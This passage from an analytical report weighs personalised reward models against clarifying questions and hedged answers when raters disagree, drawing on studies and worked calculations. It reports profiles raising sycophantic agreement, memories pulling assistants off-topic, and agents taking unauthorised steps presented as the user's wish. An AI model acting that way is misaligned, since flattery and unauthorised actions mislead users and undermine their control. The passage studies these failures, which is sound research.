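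| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 human | 8 simulated |
| Contested pairs | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Each user's agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Accuracy of the pooled model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Accuracy of separate models | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Accuracy of VPL | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Accuracy of P-RLHF | 86% | 68% | 88% |

P-RLHF, which gives each user a learned vector, gained 37 points over the pooled model on P-SOUPS and 14 on Personal-LLM, but only 4 on the human data. The starting reward model predicted 65% of TL;DR choices before any training on them. With only 1,000 training comparisons, P-RLHF scored 57% on TL;DR and the separate models scored 56%, slightly below the pooled model's 59%. Rezk and colleagues saw a larger gain on TL;DR, but users in their version differed in one simple matter of style.

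The agreement figures help explain the small gain. A pooled model that always predicted the majority's choice would match each TL;DR annotator 81–87% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%, though TL;DR has no repeated labels to check this. On those figures, knowing the individual could add only 3 to 9 points to that model's accuracy. Most of the gap between 64% and 90% arises because the actual pooled model fails to predict the majority's choice, and a developer could reduce those errors without personalising anything.

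Personalising can help people with unusual tastes. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of that user's choices, while a separate model predicted 71%. But personalising with a small amount of data can reduce accuracy. Fine-tuning the pooled model on 30 comparisons from each new Personal-LLM user lowered accuracy from 74% to 71%, even though these users never contradicted themselves. A method that had learned from many other users how to interpret a few examples reached 83% with the same 30 comparisons.

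A developer can use repeats to estimate how much personalisation could improve accuracy. In the earlier example, raters chose their side's answer about 92% of the time in one case and 66% in the other. If those rates held for every pair, personalisation could improve on a pooled model with 64% accuracy by at most 28 points in the first case and 2 in the second.

Like τ, the ceiling doesn't separate the teacher's fixed reading from a real taste. It also applies only to the request as written. Someone whose choices vary because the request is ambiguous may become completely consistent once the assistant asks what they mean, so asking can exceed a limit that personalising can't.

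None of the three datasets isolates ambiguity, and two are synthetic, with perfectly consistent users, so the link to misdiagnosis is an inference. If a user's readings of ambiguous requests vary freely from one request to the next, a developer should expect gains no better than the small ones on TL;DR. But if each user habitually reads such requests the same way, the gains could be as large as those on the synthetic datasets and as misleading as the teacher's results.

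### Losses on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues warn in their abstract that personalisation can cause up to 20% "safety misalignment". To test this, they took a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and measured how often it picked the better answer on RewardBench, a public test. The table shows its accuracy after training on P-SOUPS, where the losses were largest.

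| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 77% |
| One model with the user's identifier in the prompt | 70% | 54% |
| Pooled model | 70% | 58% |

The pooled model lost as much safety accuracy as the worst personalised one, and separate models lost the least. The same was true of separate and pooled models on the other two datasets. After training on TL;DR, for example, separate models scored 93% on safety and the pooled model 87%. These results show that further training on narrow preference data can damage a reward model, but they don't show that personalising causes the damage. A developer who may have mistaken ambiguity for taste should still test safety accuracy, because personalising would then give the user little to offset any loss.

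### Memories that don't belong in the answer

Personalisation has some drawbacks even when people's tastes really differ, but the user then gets better-suited answers in return. If the stored taste only reflects a past interpretation of an ambiguous request, the user faces the same drawbacks for little or no benefit.

Most of the evidence on these drawbacks comes from assistants that receive memories or a profile in their prompt, not from user-conditioned reward models. It applies most directly to designs that describe the user in words, such as P-GenRM, or show the assistant the user's past choices.

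*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants use memories when they shouldn't. The researchers built 1,700 questions around 20 people from a collection of long conversations and gave the questions to six language models, with and without memory. Some questions have nothing to do with the person's history, as when someone who often talks about cooking asks about the differences between HTTP and HTTPS, two standards for sending web pages. Others, which the researchers call baiting, look related to that history but don't need it. The teacher's question about a school subject for her own studies is much like these.

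On baiting questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memory. Its score fell to 59.0 with a simple system that retrieves past conversations, and to between 36.6 and 46.2 with three more elaborate memory systems. Across all models and question types, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

The harm is probably smaller than the overall drop suggests. An assistant with no memories can hardly misuse them, so it was bound to score near-perfectly on irrelevance. About half of the questions measure how similar the assistant's answers are across related questions, but a person with settled tastes sometimes wants similar answers. The questions are also synthetic. The baiting results are more convincing, because there the history looks relevant but still leads the assistant away from what the person asked.

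Hu and colleagues found that memory systems often retrieved material with little resemblance to the question instead of retrieving nothing. The models then gave each word fragment of memory more than twice as much attention, on average, as each fragment of the question. This pattern is consistent with the memories causing the bad answers, though attention alone doesn't prove that they did.

The researchers also tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the assistant used them. With GPT-4o-mini, the most helpful methods raised the score by up to 20%, but they lowered results on a separate test of recalling personal information by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved recall raised the score by at most 6.7%. Filtering by relevance might not protect the teacher, since her past questions about physics lessons are highly relevant to a new question about physics.

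### Profiles and agreement

A profile can also encourage sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

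Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic responses 30% of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations raised the rate by only 2 to 12 points for the first three models. For Llama 4 Scout, full conversations raised it by 25 points, while profiles made no significant difference.

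The profile may not explain all of the increase, because the prompt that supplied it also included an instruction to personalise the response. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the user information. A developer could test this by giving the same instruction with an empty profile.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular simulated person. They counted only inappropriate agreement, so endorsing a valid claim did not count against a model. Placing the matching person's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone explains little of the increase.

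All 14 models agreed more when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Putting a long conversation about science and coding between the profile and the message reduced the profile's own effect to 3.9 points. The messages were written for these people to provoke agreement, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often real users would meet the problem.

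The effect may depend on the assistant's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented descriptions of users. An AI judge then compared the replies with ones written without a description. If the description made no difference, the judge would find more of each trait in the personalised reply 50% of the time.

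| Situation | Trait compared | Personalised reply shows more |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Moral judgement | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's position | 70.4% |

The personalised replies were warmer when giving advice but challenged the user's view of the problem more often. In debates, they conceded more. Neutral text of the same kind had no such effect in a check with one model, so the effect came from the personal information.

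The moral-judgement result appears to conflict with the one from Jain and colleagues, since both studies used Reddit posts whose authors were at fault. Kelley and Riedl found no consistent change in how models assigned blame. However, they used random descriptions and gave no instruction to personalise, while Jain and colleagues used profiles of real people and included such an instruction. The studies also measured agreement differently. Together, they suggest that whether a profile makes a model sycophantic depends on the model and on how the developer presents the profile. *PRISM-X* suggested that tuning on everyone's ratings can also increase sycophancy.

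A preference wrongly inferred from an ambiguous request could make either effect worse. An assistant that challenges the user's framing helps only if it understands the user. If the teacher's profile wrongly describes her as avoiding technical material, the assistant might question her decision to study quantum mechanics. An assistant that leans towards agreement might instead praise an oversimplified paragraph in her essay because her profile indicates that she likes things simple. None of these studies tested profiles built from misread requests, so this is a prediction.

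### Preferences that go out of date

Real tastes can also change after the model has learned them. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) simulated this in *PEARL* using PRISM ratings. They trained a model on part of each user's history, then reversed the later ratings for some users, so that those users' favourite answers became their least favourite. For each request, the model chose one of four recorded answers. The table shows the average rating of its choices on a scale from 0 to 1.

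| Users with reversed ratings | Model never updated | Random choice | Ordinary updates | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.548 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.537 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

The averages for the model without updates fall almost exactly on a straight line, which implies a rating of about 0.67 for users whose preferences stayed the same and 0.42 for those whose preferences reversed. For the second group, using an outdated preference was much worse than choosing at random.

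People probably rarely reverse their preferences completely, since most participants in *PRISM-X* stood by the preferences they had described two years earlier. But the teacher's apparent preference reverses whenever she switches between preparing lessons and her own studies, so a stored estimate of it can go out of date within a day.

PEARL updates the model after the user rates an answer, and tracks recent errors for each user with the formula

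new error level = 0.3 × old error level + 0.7 × latest error

If the error level is 0.1 and the next prediction is wrong by 0.8, the level jumps to 0.59. The model then becomes more likely to try answers for which its predictions are uncertain. When an error is larger than the user's recent average, PEARL also reduces the model's confidence in the features of that answer, but not in other features. If a user starts to want longer answers, for example, the model doesn't have to relearn that they want accurate ones.

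This works well for a lasting change, which is what Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated, but it would suit the teacher less well. A model that always followed her latest feedback would be wrong every time if she alternated between her two purposes, and about half the time if she switched at random. She would also have to read and rate an unsuitable answer to make each correction, whereas a single question about the intended reader would have told the assistant what she needed before it wrote anything.

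### Could the assistant work out the reading itself?

A defender of personalisation could reply that the problem is using one fixed vector for each user. A model given more context, such as earlier messages or similar past requests, might infer what the user means by the current request without a clarifying question.

The teacher's case shows when this could succeed. Suppose nine in ten of her physics questions are for her pupils. If she opens a new chat and asks about the cat, her history favours the pupils by 9 to 1, and the assistant will be wrong whenever she is asking for herself. Now suppose she has just mentioned a university seminar, which she is 20 times as likely to do when asking for herself as when asking for her pupils. The odds become 20 to 9 that she is asking for herself, a probability of 69%. The current conversation can outweigh her history, but only if it contains a clue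 about whom the question is for.

Some indirect evidence supports the reply. EXACT, for example, got better results in small samples by using the most similar past request. Jain and colleagues asked two models to infer each student's political views from two weeks of conversation. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Models can therefore infer some facts that users have not stated, but inferring a lasting political view is different from inferring the purpose of a single request.

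Hu and colleagues' results on baiting questions count against the reply. The memories that misled the models were often very similar to the question, with an average similarity of around 80% for one memory system. A method such as EXACT could make the same mistake with the teacher, because the past request most similar to her question about the cat may be one she made for a physics lesson.

Better inference may also increase sycophancy. In a study by Jain and colleagues, models' explanations of policy were closer to a student's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale, when the models accurately inferred the student's politics than when they could not.

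In the test proposed earlier, participants write notes before seeing any answers, and a developer could use those notes to check the reply directly. The model would predict what each person meant from their history and the current conversation, and the developer would compare its predictions with the notes. The most useful participants would be people like the teacher, whose latest request means something different from most of their earlier ones. The developer should also check how often the model is right when it assigns a guess a 90% probability, because a confident wrong guess would leave the teacher with the same plain answer and no clarifying question.

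## What asking costs when people have stable differences

A developer can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose all the raters understood the request about Schrödinger's cat the same way, but some always like short answers and others always like depth. The developer blames the wording of the request and trains the assistant to ask "How much detail would you like?" or to give both explanations in one answer. Ruth, who always wants the short version, now has to say so every time or skip the part she doesn't want.

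### The same question every time

People don't seem to mind being asked about their preferences once. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half got an answer from an assistant straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone do it. Those who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 versus 4.9 out of 7) and felt more strongly that it understood what mattered to them (5.4 versus 4.9). They rated the extra effort at only 2.8 out of 7.

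Each person saw three scenarios with different questions, so the study doesn't show how people would feel about being asked the same question many times. Answering takes little time. In an online shopping experiment reported in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people took about 7 seconds on average to answer a yes-or-no question. The students whose conversations Jain and colleagues collected averaged 90 queries in two weeks. Answering one yes-or-no question per query would have taken the average student about 11 minutes in total, but open questions take longer, and this estimate leaves out the irritation of repeating oneself.

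The training methods described earlier do nothing to stop the repetition, because they score each conversation separately. Ruth's hundredth "short, please" improves the answer as much as her first did, so the model gets the same reward for asking.

An assistant that remembered Ruth's replies would have less reason to ask. If she wants the short version 92% of the time, an assistant that remembered this would be right 92% of the time without asking, and a reply could add at most 8 percentage points. In the reward that Berant and colleagues used, the penalty of 20 for each question would outweigh that gain. For someone who keeps to their usual preference only 66% of the time, a reply could add up to 34 points, but only if the person knows what they want today and isn't just wavering.

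In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the burden of needless questions. Eight models served simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to one more if hard to read and up to one more if not worth asking, for instance because the customer had already given the answer. An AI judge decided how much to add in each case. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the attention score 75% of the time.

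With no limit on questions, the models asked 2.84 per session. Limits of one to three questions cut the attention cost by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. When the model checked each proposed question against the customer's earlier replies, the attention cost fell by a further 13%, with little loss of reward.

Ruth might benefit more than this, because the memory in that experiment lasted only one session. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, likewise flags questions that an agent repeats or that the task has already answered. An assistant that asked Ruth about detail once in each of a hundred conversations could do well on both measures. A developer can find the problem only by following the same user across conversations and counting how often that user's answer changes.

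### Replies that do not predict choices

A question about taste is useful only if the user's reply predicts which answer they will prefer. This looks easy with simulated users, because they can be told how to reply. Li and colleagues instructed theirs to answer only what was asked, in under 20 words, and to push back if the question was vague.

Real people are less dependable, even about simple facts. Zou and colleagues showed crowdworkers a product's description, hid it, and then asked yes-or-no questions to help a search system find the product. The system ignored mistaken replies and used the correct ones for one group, but used whatever the person said for the other.

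| | System used correct replies | System used people's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Wrong replies | 17% | 12% |
| "Not sure" | 10% | 10% |
| Average questions answered per product | 11 | 21 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

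The group whose mistakes counted gave slightly fewer wrong replies but had a much worse experience, presumably because each mistake led the system to ask worse questions. The search algorithm dates from 2020. A current assistant would probably recover better from mistakes, but its users would have a harder task because they would have no description of their own tastes to read first.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well people can describe what they like. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants could look at their past choices as they wrote, and their bonus could depend on how well the agent chose. Ellis and Huang then compared the agent's predictions with the participants' own choices from 13 new pairs.

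| What the agent knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |
| A description that an AI model wrote from those choices | 73% |

Written instructions gave two-thirds of the improvement that past choices did, so asking did help. But two suitably selected past choices worked as well as the instructions. The last row suggests that the preferences could be put into words but that participants had trouble doing so. Participants also had little idea which source worked better for them. When the two differed in accuracy, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

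Preferences about prose may be easier or harder to describe than preferences about lotteries, which have known odds and prizes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied preferences about AI answers directly, using 1,396 people from PRISM. Before their conversations, these people had rated the importance of qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy. Those who gave a quality higher priority favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not give noticeably more weight to the text features the researchers had chosen to represent it. Someone who says "I care most about facts" may therefore be sincere and still give an assistant little idea of what to write differently.

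Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher out of 100. For someone who had asked for shorter answers in every earlier conversation, the estimated effect was 3.5 points smaller than for someone who had made no such request, which still leaves roughly 2 points in favour of the longer answer. The automatic rules for detecting requests missed about four in five of them, so the true relationship could be stronger. Even so, giving shorter answers to everyone who asks for them could disappoint some of those people.

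In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) compared the stated tastes of 60 readers with the choices each reader made between 100 pairs of creative texts. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the stated tastes were of limited use for modelling the choices.

None of this proves that a user-conditioned reward model would do better. In the PRISM analysis, personal information of any kind, including people's past ratings, improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a better pooled model improved it by 1.11. Most participants had held about six conversations, which is little to learn from, and a developer who replaced questions with inferred preferences would face the same shortage of data.

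### One answer for both camps

A hedged answer avoids the unreliable reply but gives no user the explanation they most wanted. In the earlier example, people scored their favourite explanation of the cat 3, the mixed one 2 and the other 0. With two equal groups of users, always giving one group's favourite averages 1.5, and always giving the mixed explanation averages 2. An assistant that knew each user's taste would score 3 with every user on every request, one point more than hedging. If people scored the mixed explanation only 1, hedging would be worse on average than always giving one group's favourite.

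How well asking compares depends on how reliable the replies are. Suppose 73% were right, 10% unsure and 17% wrong, as in the shopping experiment's first group, and unsure users got one of the two explanations at random. Asking would then average about 2.3 points. It would beat a mixed answer worth 2 points only if the extra turn reduced the value to the user by less than about a third of a point.

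Some preferences conflict, so one answer cannot satisfy them all without repeating itself. For example, it cannot be both formal and chatty throughout, or both a numbered list and flowing prose. Length is a special case, because an answer that contains both a short version and a long version is long. Putting the short version first helps, since Ruth can stop reading after two sentences, but she has to know that the rest is optional.

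The human evidence on hedging is indirect, but it suggests that average ratings would hide any harm to users who want short answers. Longer answers earned higher ratings in PRISM, while phrases expressing caution made almost no difference (0.05 points). In later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model, phrases that introduced several viewpoints made no difference either. A hedged answer could therefore do well on average because it is longer. Using rules to identify requests, Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants asked for longer answers and 7% asked for shorter ones. If so few users want brevity, a developer has to look at their ratings separately to see whether hedging has made the assistant worse for them.

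### Waiting for a reply

In a chat, a clarifying question delays the answer by a few seconds, but it can delay an agent working alone by much longer. Suppose an agent is ten minutes into a two-hour task when it stops to ask whether the report should use bullet points. If the user doesn't return until the end of the two hours, the work is delayed by 110 minutes for a question that takes 7 seconds to answer.

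This matters more as people supervise agents less closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data from Anthropic in which even experienced users left more than 90% of an agent's steps alone. On complex tasks, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The figures don't show how long the pauses delayed the work or whether the questions were worth asking. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes the difficulty as distinguishing gaps an agent can fill by research from those only the user can fill. An agent that stops to ask about every gap loses most of the independence that makes it useful.

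Abandonment is harder to measure. Some people in the shopping experiment tired of answering even though the researchers were paying them, so ordinary customers might give up sooner. But customers looking for something they want might persist longer. Questions can also make the agent less effective. Deng and colleagues attribute the levelling-off they saw at higher question limits to redundant exchanges that cluttered the conversation.

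An assistant can ask a question without delaying the work. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on conversational search, points out that web searchers can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results. A writing assistant could similarly produce the short explanation and offer the long one underneath. In the dialogues examined in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people mostly acted first and then asked whether they had done the right thing, while the AI models did not follow this pattern. Acting first is usually better for differences in taste, where a wrong guess is easy to correct.

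### Why a needless question usually does less harm

The drawbacks of asking differ in kind from those of personalising wrongly. If Ruth can answer the question, she loses one turn but still gets the explanation she wanted. The primary-school teacher whose profile records that she dislikes technical prose gets the wrong explanation and may never learn that another was available.

The developer is also more likely to discover the needless question. If Ruth has replied "short" to all 30 questions in the logs, that is strong evidence that she has a stable preference and that the assistant should stop asking. In effect, normal use has repeated the labelling exercise. The teacher's logs, by contrast, show a run of plain answers that she accepted, which looks like confirmation that the model was right.

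The amount of harm each mistake does still matters. Suppose a needless question does 0.2 points of harm on the scale above and a wrong explanation does 3. One wrong explanation then does as much harm as 15 needless questions. If a learned preference would be wrong for fewer than one request in 15, asking every time does more harm than relying on the preference, even though each question does little harm on its own. This could easily be the case for a developer whose users have very steady tastes.

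The argument also assumes that users look at what they get. A defender of asking would say that questions let users see and correct the preferences an assistant uses. Ruth can see that the assistant is acting on "short" and can change her mind, but she cannot inspect a learned vector. Participants in *PRISM-X* also preferred methods that relied on deliberate input.

The smart lock experiment supports part of this reply. People asked for a change because of their preferences in 11% of cases after answering questions, compared with 19% without questions, so the answers they received seem to have fitted them better. But Zheng and colleagues had also planted a mistake in two of the three answers each person saw. These answers followed the person's preference but broke a requirement stated in the request. For example, one might recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they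 wished, but that would arrive after their one-week deadline.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered clarifying questions accepted both good and bad answers more often. The effect was concentrated in the parts of the answer that the questions had addressed. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in one of those parts and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. They also spent about 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each answer, which may well exceed the time they spent replying to the questions, but some of that saving came from checking less.

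So users can see the preference an answer is built on without examining the answer. This weakens the claim that asking takes an extra turn but leads to the right result, though it doesn't favour personalising instead. The answers that followed questions were also tailored to the replies, so the experiment could not separate the effect of being asked from that of reading a tailored answer. If tailoring makes people less careful, a user-conditioned reward model would have the same effect without showing users what it had assumed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant itself should check more carefully the parts of an answer that draw on a user's reply.

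### When a question cannot settle the matter

The argument for asking is weakest when users cannot put their taste into words. Someone may recognise a style they like but be unable to give a useful answer to "What tone would you like?" If they say "friendly" and dislike the result, they have used up a turn and still have an answer they don't want. The assistant can instead show two short openings and let the user pick one, which turns the question into a preference comparison. The lottery experiment suggests that an assistant could learn as much from a couple of well-chosen comparisons as from a written description, and users would need to make them only once if the assistant kept the result. A developer who stores these results is building a small user-conditioned model, the approach that suited these users from the start.

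Unattended agents are another exception, because nobody is there to reply. An agent booking a flight at three in the morning can wait and risk losing the fare, or guess whether the passenger wants a window or an aisle seat. A reliable record of the passenger's past choices would be more useful than a question. The risk is that the agent infers too much from the record, for example by paying £60 extra for a window seat because the passenger likes them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences determine an action from cases where they don't. It warns that an agent may take a step the user never authorised and present it as what they wanted.

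The agent can often postpone the choice without stopping work. Liu and colleagues' benchmark separates tools that look up or check information from tools that change something. An agent could similarly keep comparing flights while it waits for an answer, and hold back only the purchase. For choices that are easy to reverse, such as the format of a report, it can follow the known preference and record what it assumed. This limits the delay, but when the fare is about to expire, the agent still needs a person's decision or prior permission to buy.

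Asking fails in a different way when raters disagree about what the assistant should do for any user. One rater may think it should explain how to pick a lock, while another thinks it should refuse. They understand the request the same way and would give the same labels a month later, so the restated-request test would classify their dispute as a difference in taste. Such disputes accounted for many of the most divisive requests in WildBench.

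If the assistant asks "Would you like the instructions or a refusal?", it lets the person who wants the instructions decide. Their reply is easy to predict and gives no information about the interests of whoever owns the lock. PRISM participants rated answers with refusal language lower, by 2.14 points per standard deviation, so training on users' satisfaction would also favour giving the instructions. The other repairs don't protect the owner either. A hedged answer that covers both views still contains the instructions, and a user-conditioned reward model would learn which users dislike being refused, so the assistant would refuse them less.

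The developer has to settle these cases with a rule that applies to everyone, and to justify that rule on grounds other than the user's preferences. A clarifying question can still supply a fact the rule depends on. For example, before explaining a dose of medicine, the assistant may need to ask whether it is for a child or an adult, and the rule then determines how it should respond to either answer.

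## Choosing a repair when the explanation is uncertain

A developer may run every test described so far and still not know why raters disagreed. Restating the request might settle only half the split votes about science explanations, and the budget may not cover testing every kind of request. The developer can still choose a repair by estimating how likely each explanation for the disagreement is and how much worse the results would be if the repair were based on the wrong one.

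### Putting numbers on the mistakes

The calculation covers one kind of request at a time, such as explanations of scientific terms:

1. Set aside splits that come from errors in an answer or from disputes over whether the assistant should comply, because neither repair suits them.
2. Estimate p, the probability that a split comes from ambiguity. A first estimate is the share of split pairs on which raters agree once the request states the reading.
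3. Estimate what each repair is worth to the user under each explanation, including the effort of replying.
4. Weight the two results by p and 1 − p, and choose the repair with the highest average.
5. Change the least certain estimates and check whether the choice changes.

The earlier rule for querying, personalising or denoising cannot supply p, because a stable reading and a stable taste look the same to it.

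The values in this worked example are illustrative. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and a hedged one 0.75. Asking the user a question subtracts 0.15. An ambiguous request has two equally likely readings, and the one the user intends changes from one request to the next.

| Repair | If the reading changes each time | If the taste is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Ask every time | 0.85 | 0.85 |
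| Hedge | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If p is the probability that ambiguity caused the split, personalising scores 0.90 − 0.40p on average. Asking always scores 0.85, so it beats personalising when p exceeds 0.125. Hedging beats personalising when p exceeds 0.375, but it never beats asking. Asking is therefore the best choice even when p is only 0.2.

That conclusion assumes that every user can give a useful reply. Suppose only 60% can, and the assistant guesses for the rest. Asking then earns 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.50) − 0.15 = 0.65, which is less than a hedged answer earns. Hedging is better than asking whenever fewer than 80% of users can reply usefully.

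When a reply doesn't help, the assistant could use the user model instead of a coin toss. That would raise the value of asking to 0.81 for stable tastes but leave it at 0.65 for changing readings. Asking would still never be the best option, because personalising is better when p is below 0.375 and hedging is better when p is above it.

### Which estimates matter most

The table shows how each threshold moves when one illustrative value changes.

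| Choice | Original threshold | Changed value | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask instead of personalising | p above 0.125 | A question costs 0.25 | p above 0.375 |
| Ask instead of personalising | p above 0.125 | The user model earns 0.80 for stable tastes | Any p |
| Hedge instead of personalising | p above 0.375 | A hedged answer is worth 0.65 | p above 0.625 |
| Hedge instead of asking | Under 80% reply usefully | A hedged answer is worth 0.65 | Under 60% reply usefully |

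The threshold of 0.125 is sensitive to small changes in the assumed values because asking and personalising are only 0.05 apart when the taste is stable. Each extra 0.01 deducted for asking a question raises the threshold by 0.025. The 0.90 for the user model is also optimistic, since the user-conditioned models described earlier predicted real people's choices less accurately. A more realistic, lower figure would favour asking.

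The assumption of equally likely readings also favours asking. If one reading is right 80% of the time, guessing scores an average of 0.80 even when the request is ambiguous. Asking then beats personalising only when p exceeds 0.50.

High stakes favour asking. If a wrong answer is worth −1, personalising is worth at most 0.80, and asking is better at every value of p. Booking the wrong flight may be that bad, but giving slightly too much detail in an explanation rarely is.

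A developer who knows what caused past disagreement still doesn't know how often one person's meaning changes. Nine in ten of the primary-school teacher's physics questions are for her pupils, so a user model that always assumes this gets 0.90 on them. The table's 0.50 does not apply to her, even though ambiguity caused the disagreement. The developer needs to follow her across requests to learn how often her meaning changes.

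### Asking once, or until the replies agree

The assistant could ask once and reuse the reply. Over ten requests, this averages 0.985 if the user's taste is stable, because the user answers only one question. If the reading changes each time, the assistant gets the first request right and guesses the other nine, for an average of (0.85 + 9 × 0.50)/10 = 0.535. Asking once therefore beats asking every time only when p is below 0.30.

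The number of requests does not affect that threshold. On each later request, reusing the reply avoids the 0.15 penalty for asking a question, but it brings an average loss of 0.50 if the reading changes. Reuse therefore breaks even when the probability of a change is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. If the penalty for a question is only 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.10.

On these figures, asking once also beats a learned user model at every p. This assumes, optimistically, that people describe their tastes perfectly. In the lottery experiment, past choices predicted new ones slightly better than written instructions did. If the stated preference leads to the right answer less than 91.5% of the time, the learned model is better for stable tastes.

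An assistant can also keep asking until p falls below 0.30, then reuse the reply. Suppose p starts at 0.50. A user with a stable taste always gives the same reply, while a user whose reading changes gives two matching replies half the time. Two matching replies lower p to 0.33, and a third lowers it to 0.20, so the assistant can stop asking. If any of the three replies differs, it keeps asking.

| Policy over ten requests, with p = 0.50 | Average value |
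|---|---|
| Ask until three replies match, then reuse the reply | 0.87 |
| Ask every time | 0.85 |
| Ask once and reuse the reply | 0.76 |
| Hedge | 0.75 |
| Personalise | 0.70 |

A quarter of the users with changing readings would give three matching replies by chance, so the assistant should ask again occasionally.

### When users can correct the answer

A question may be unnecessary if the user can easily correct a wrong answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility in a method called REVOIR. At each turn, it compares two quantities:

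value of asking = expected value of the answer after a reply − cost of the question and reply

value of acting = expected value of acting now + expected value of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction

To estimate the value of asking a question and of answering directly, a language model writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each goal would reply to the question or correct the answer. The assistant asks only if asking has the higher value.

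Suppose the assistant has an even chance of guessing the right reading, and users correct every wrong answer, with each correction reducing the value of the exchange by 0.20. Answering first is then worth 1 − (0.50 × 0.20) = 0.90, compared with 0.85 for asking. But if users correct only half of the wrong answers, answering first is worth 0.70. To match asking, they would have to correct at least seven in eight. The assistant can't count on the teacher to correct it, because she might not notice that her plain explanation could have been technical.

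Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model as the user. With a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct answers than when the first answer was final, while the other methods needed more. Reducing uncertainty doesn't help the user if the answer stays the same. Methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR when the first answer was final, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

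Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above its low setting did not replace the calculation. At the higher settings, the model asked very few questions, and its accuracy did not improve consistently.

### Letting the user model decide when to ask

So far the choice has been one repair for every request of a given kind. A combined design can personalise some requests and ask about others. It scores an answer y to a request x with

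score(y) = Σ_m q(m | user, conversation) × r(x, y, m, user)

Here q is the probability of each reading m, and r is how much this user would like the answer under that reading. The formula separates what a request means from what the user likes. If the teacher replies that an explanation is for her pupils, that changes q for that request, while saying that she dislikes bullet points changes r.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a rule for deciding when to ask:

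net value = expected value of the best answer after a reply − value of the best answer now − cost of the question

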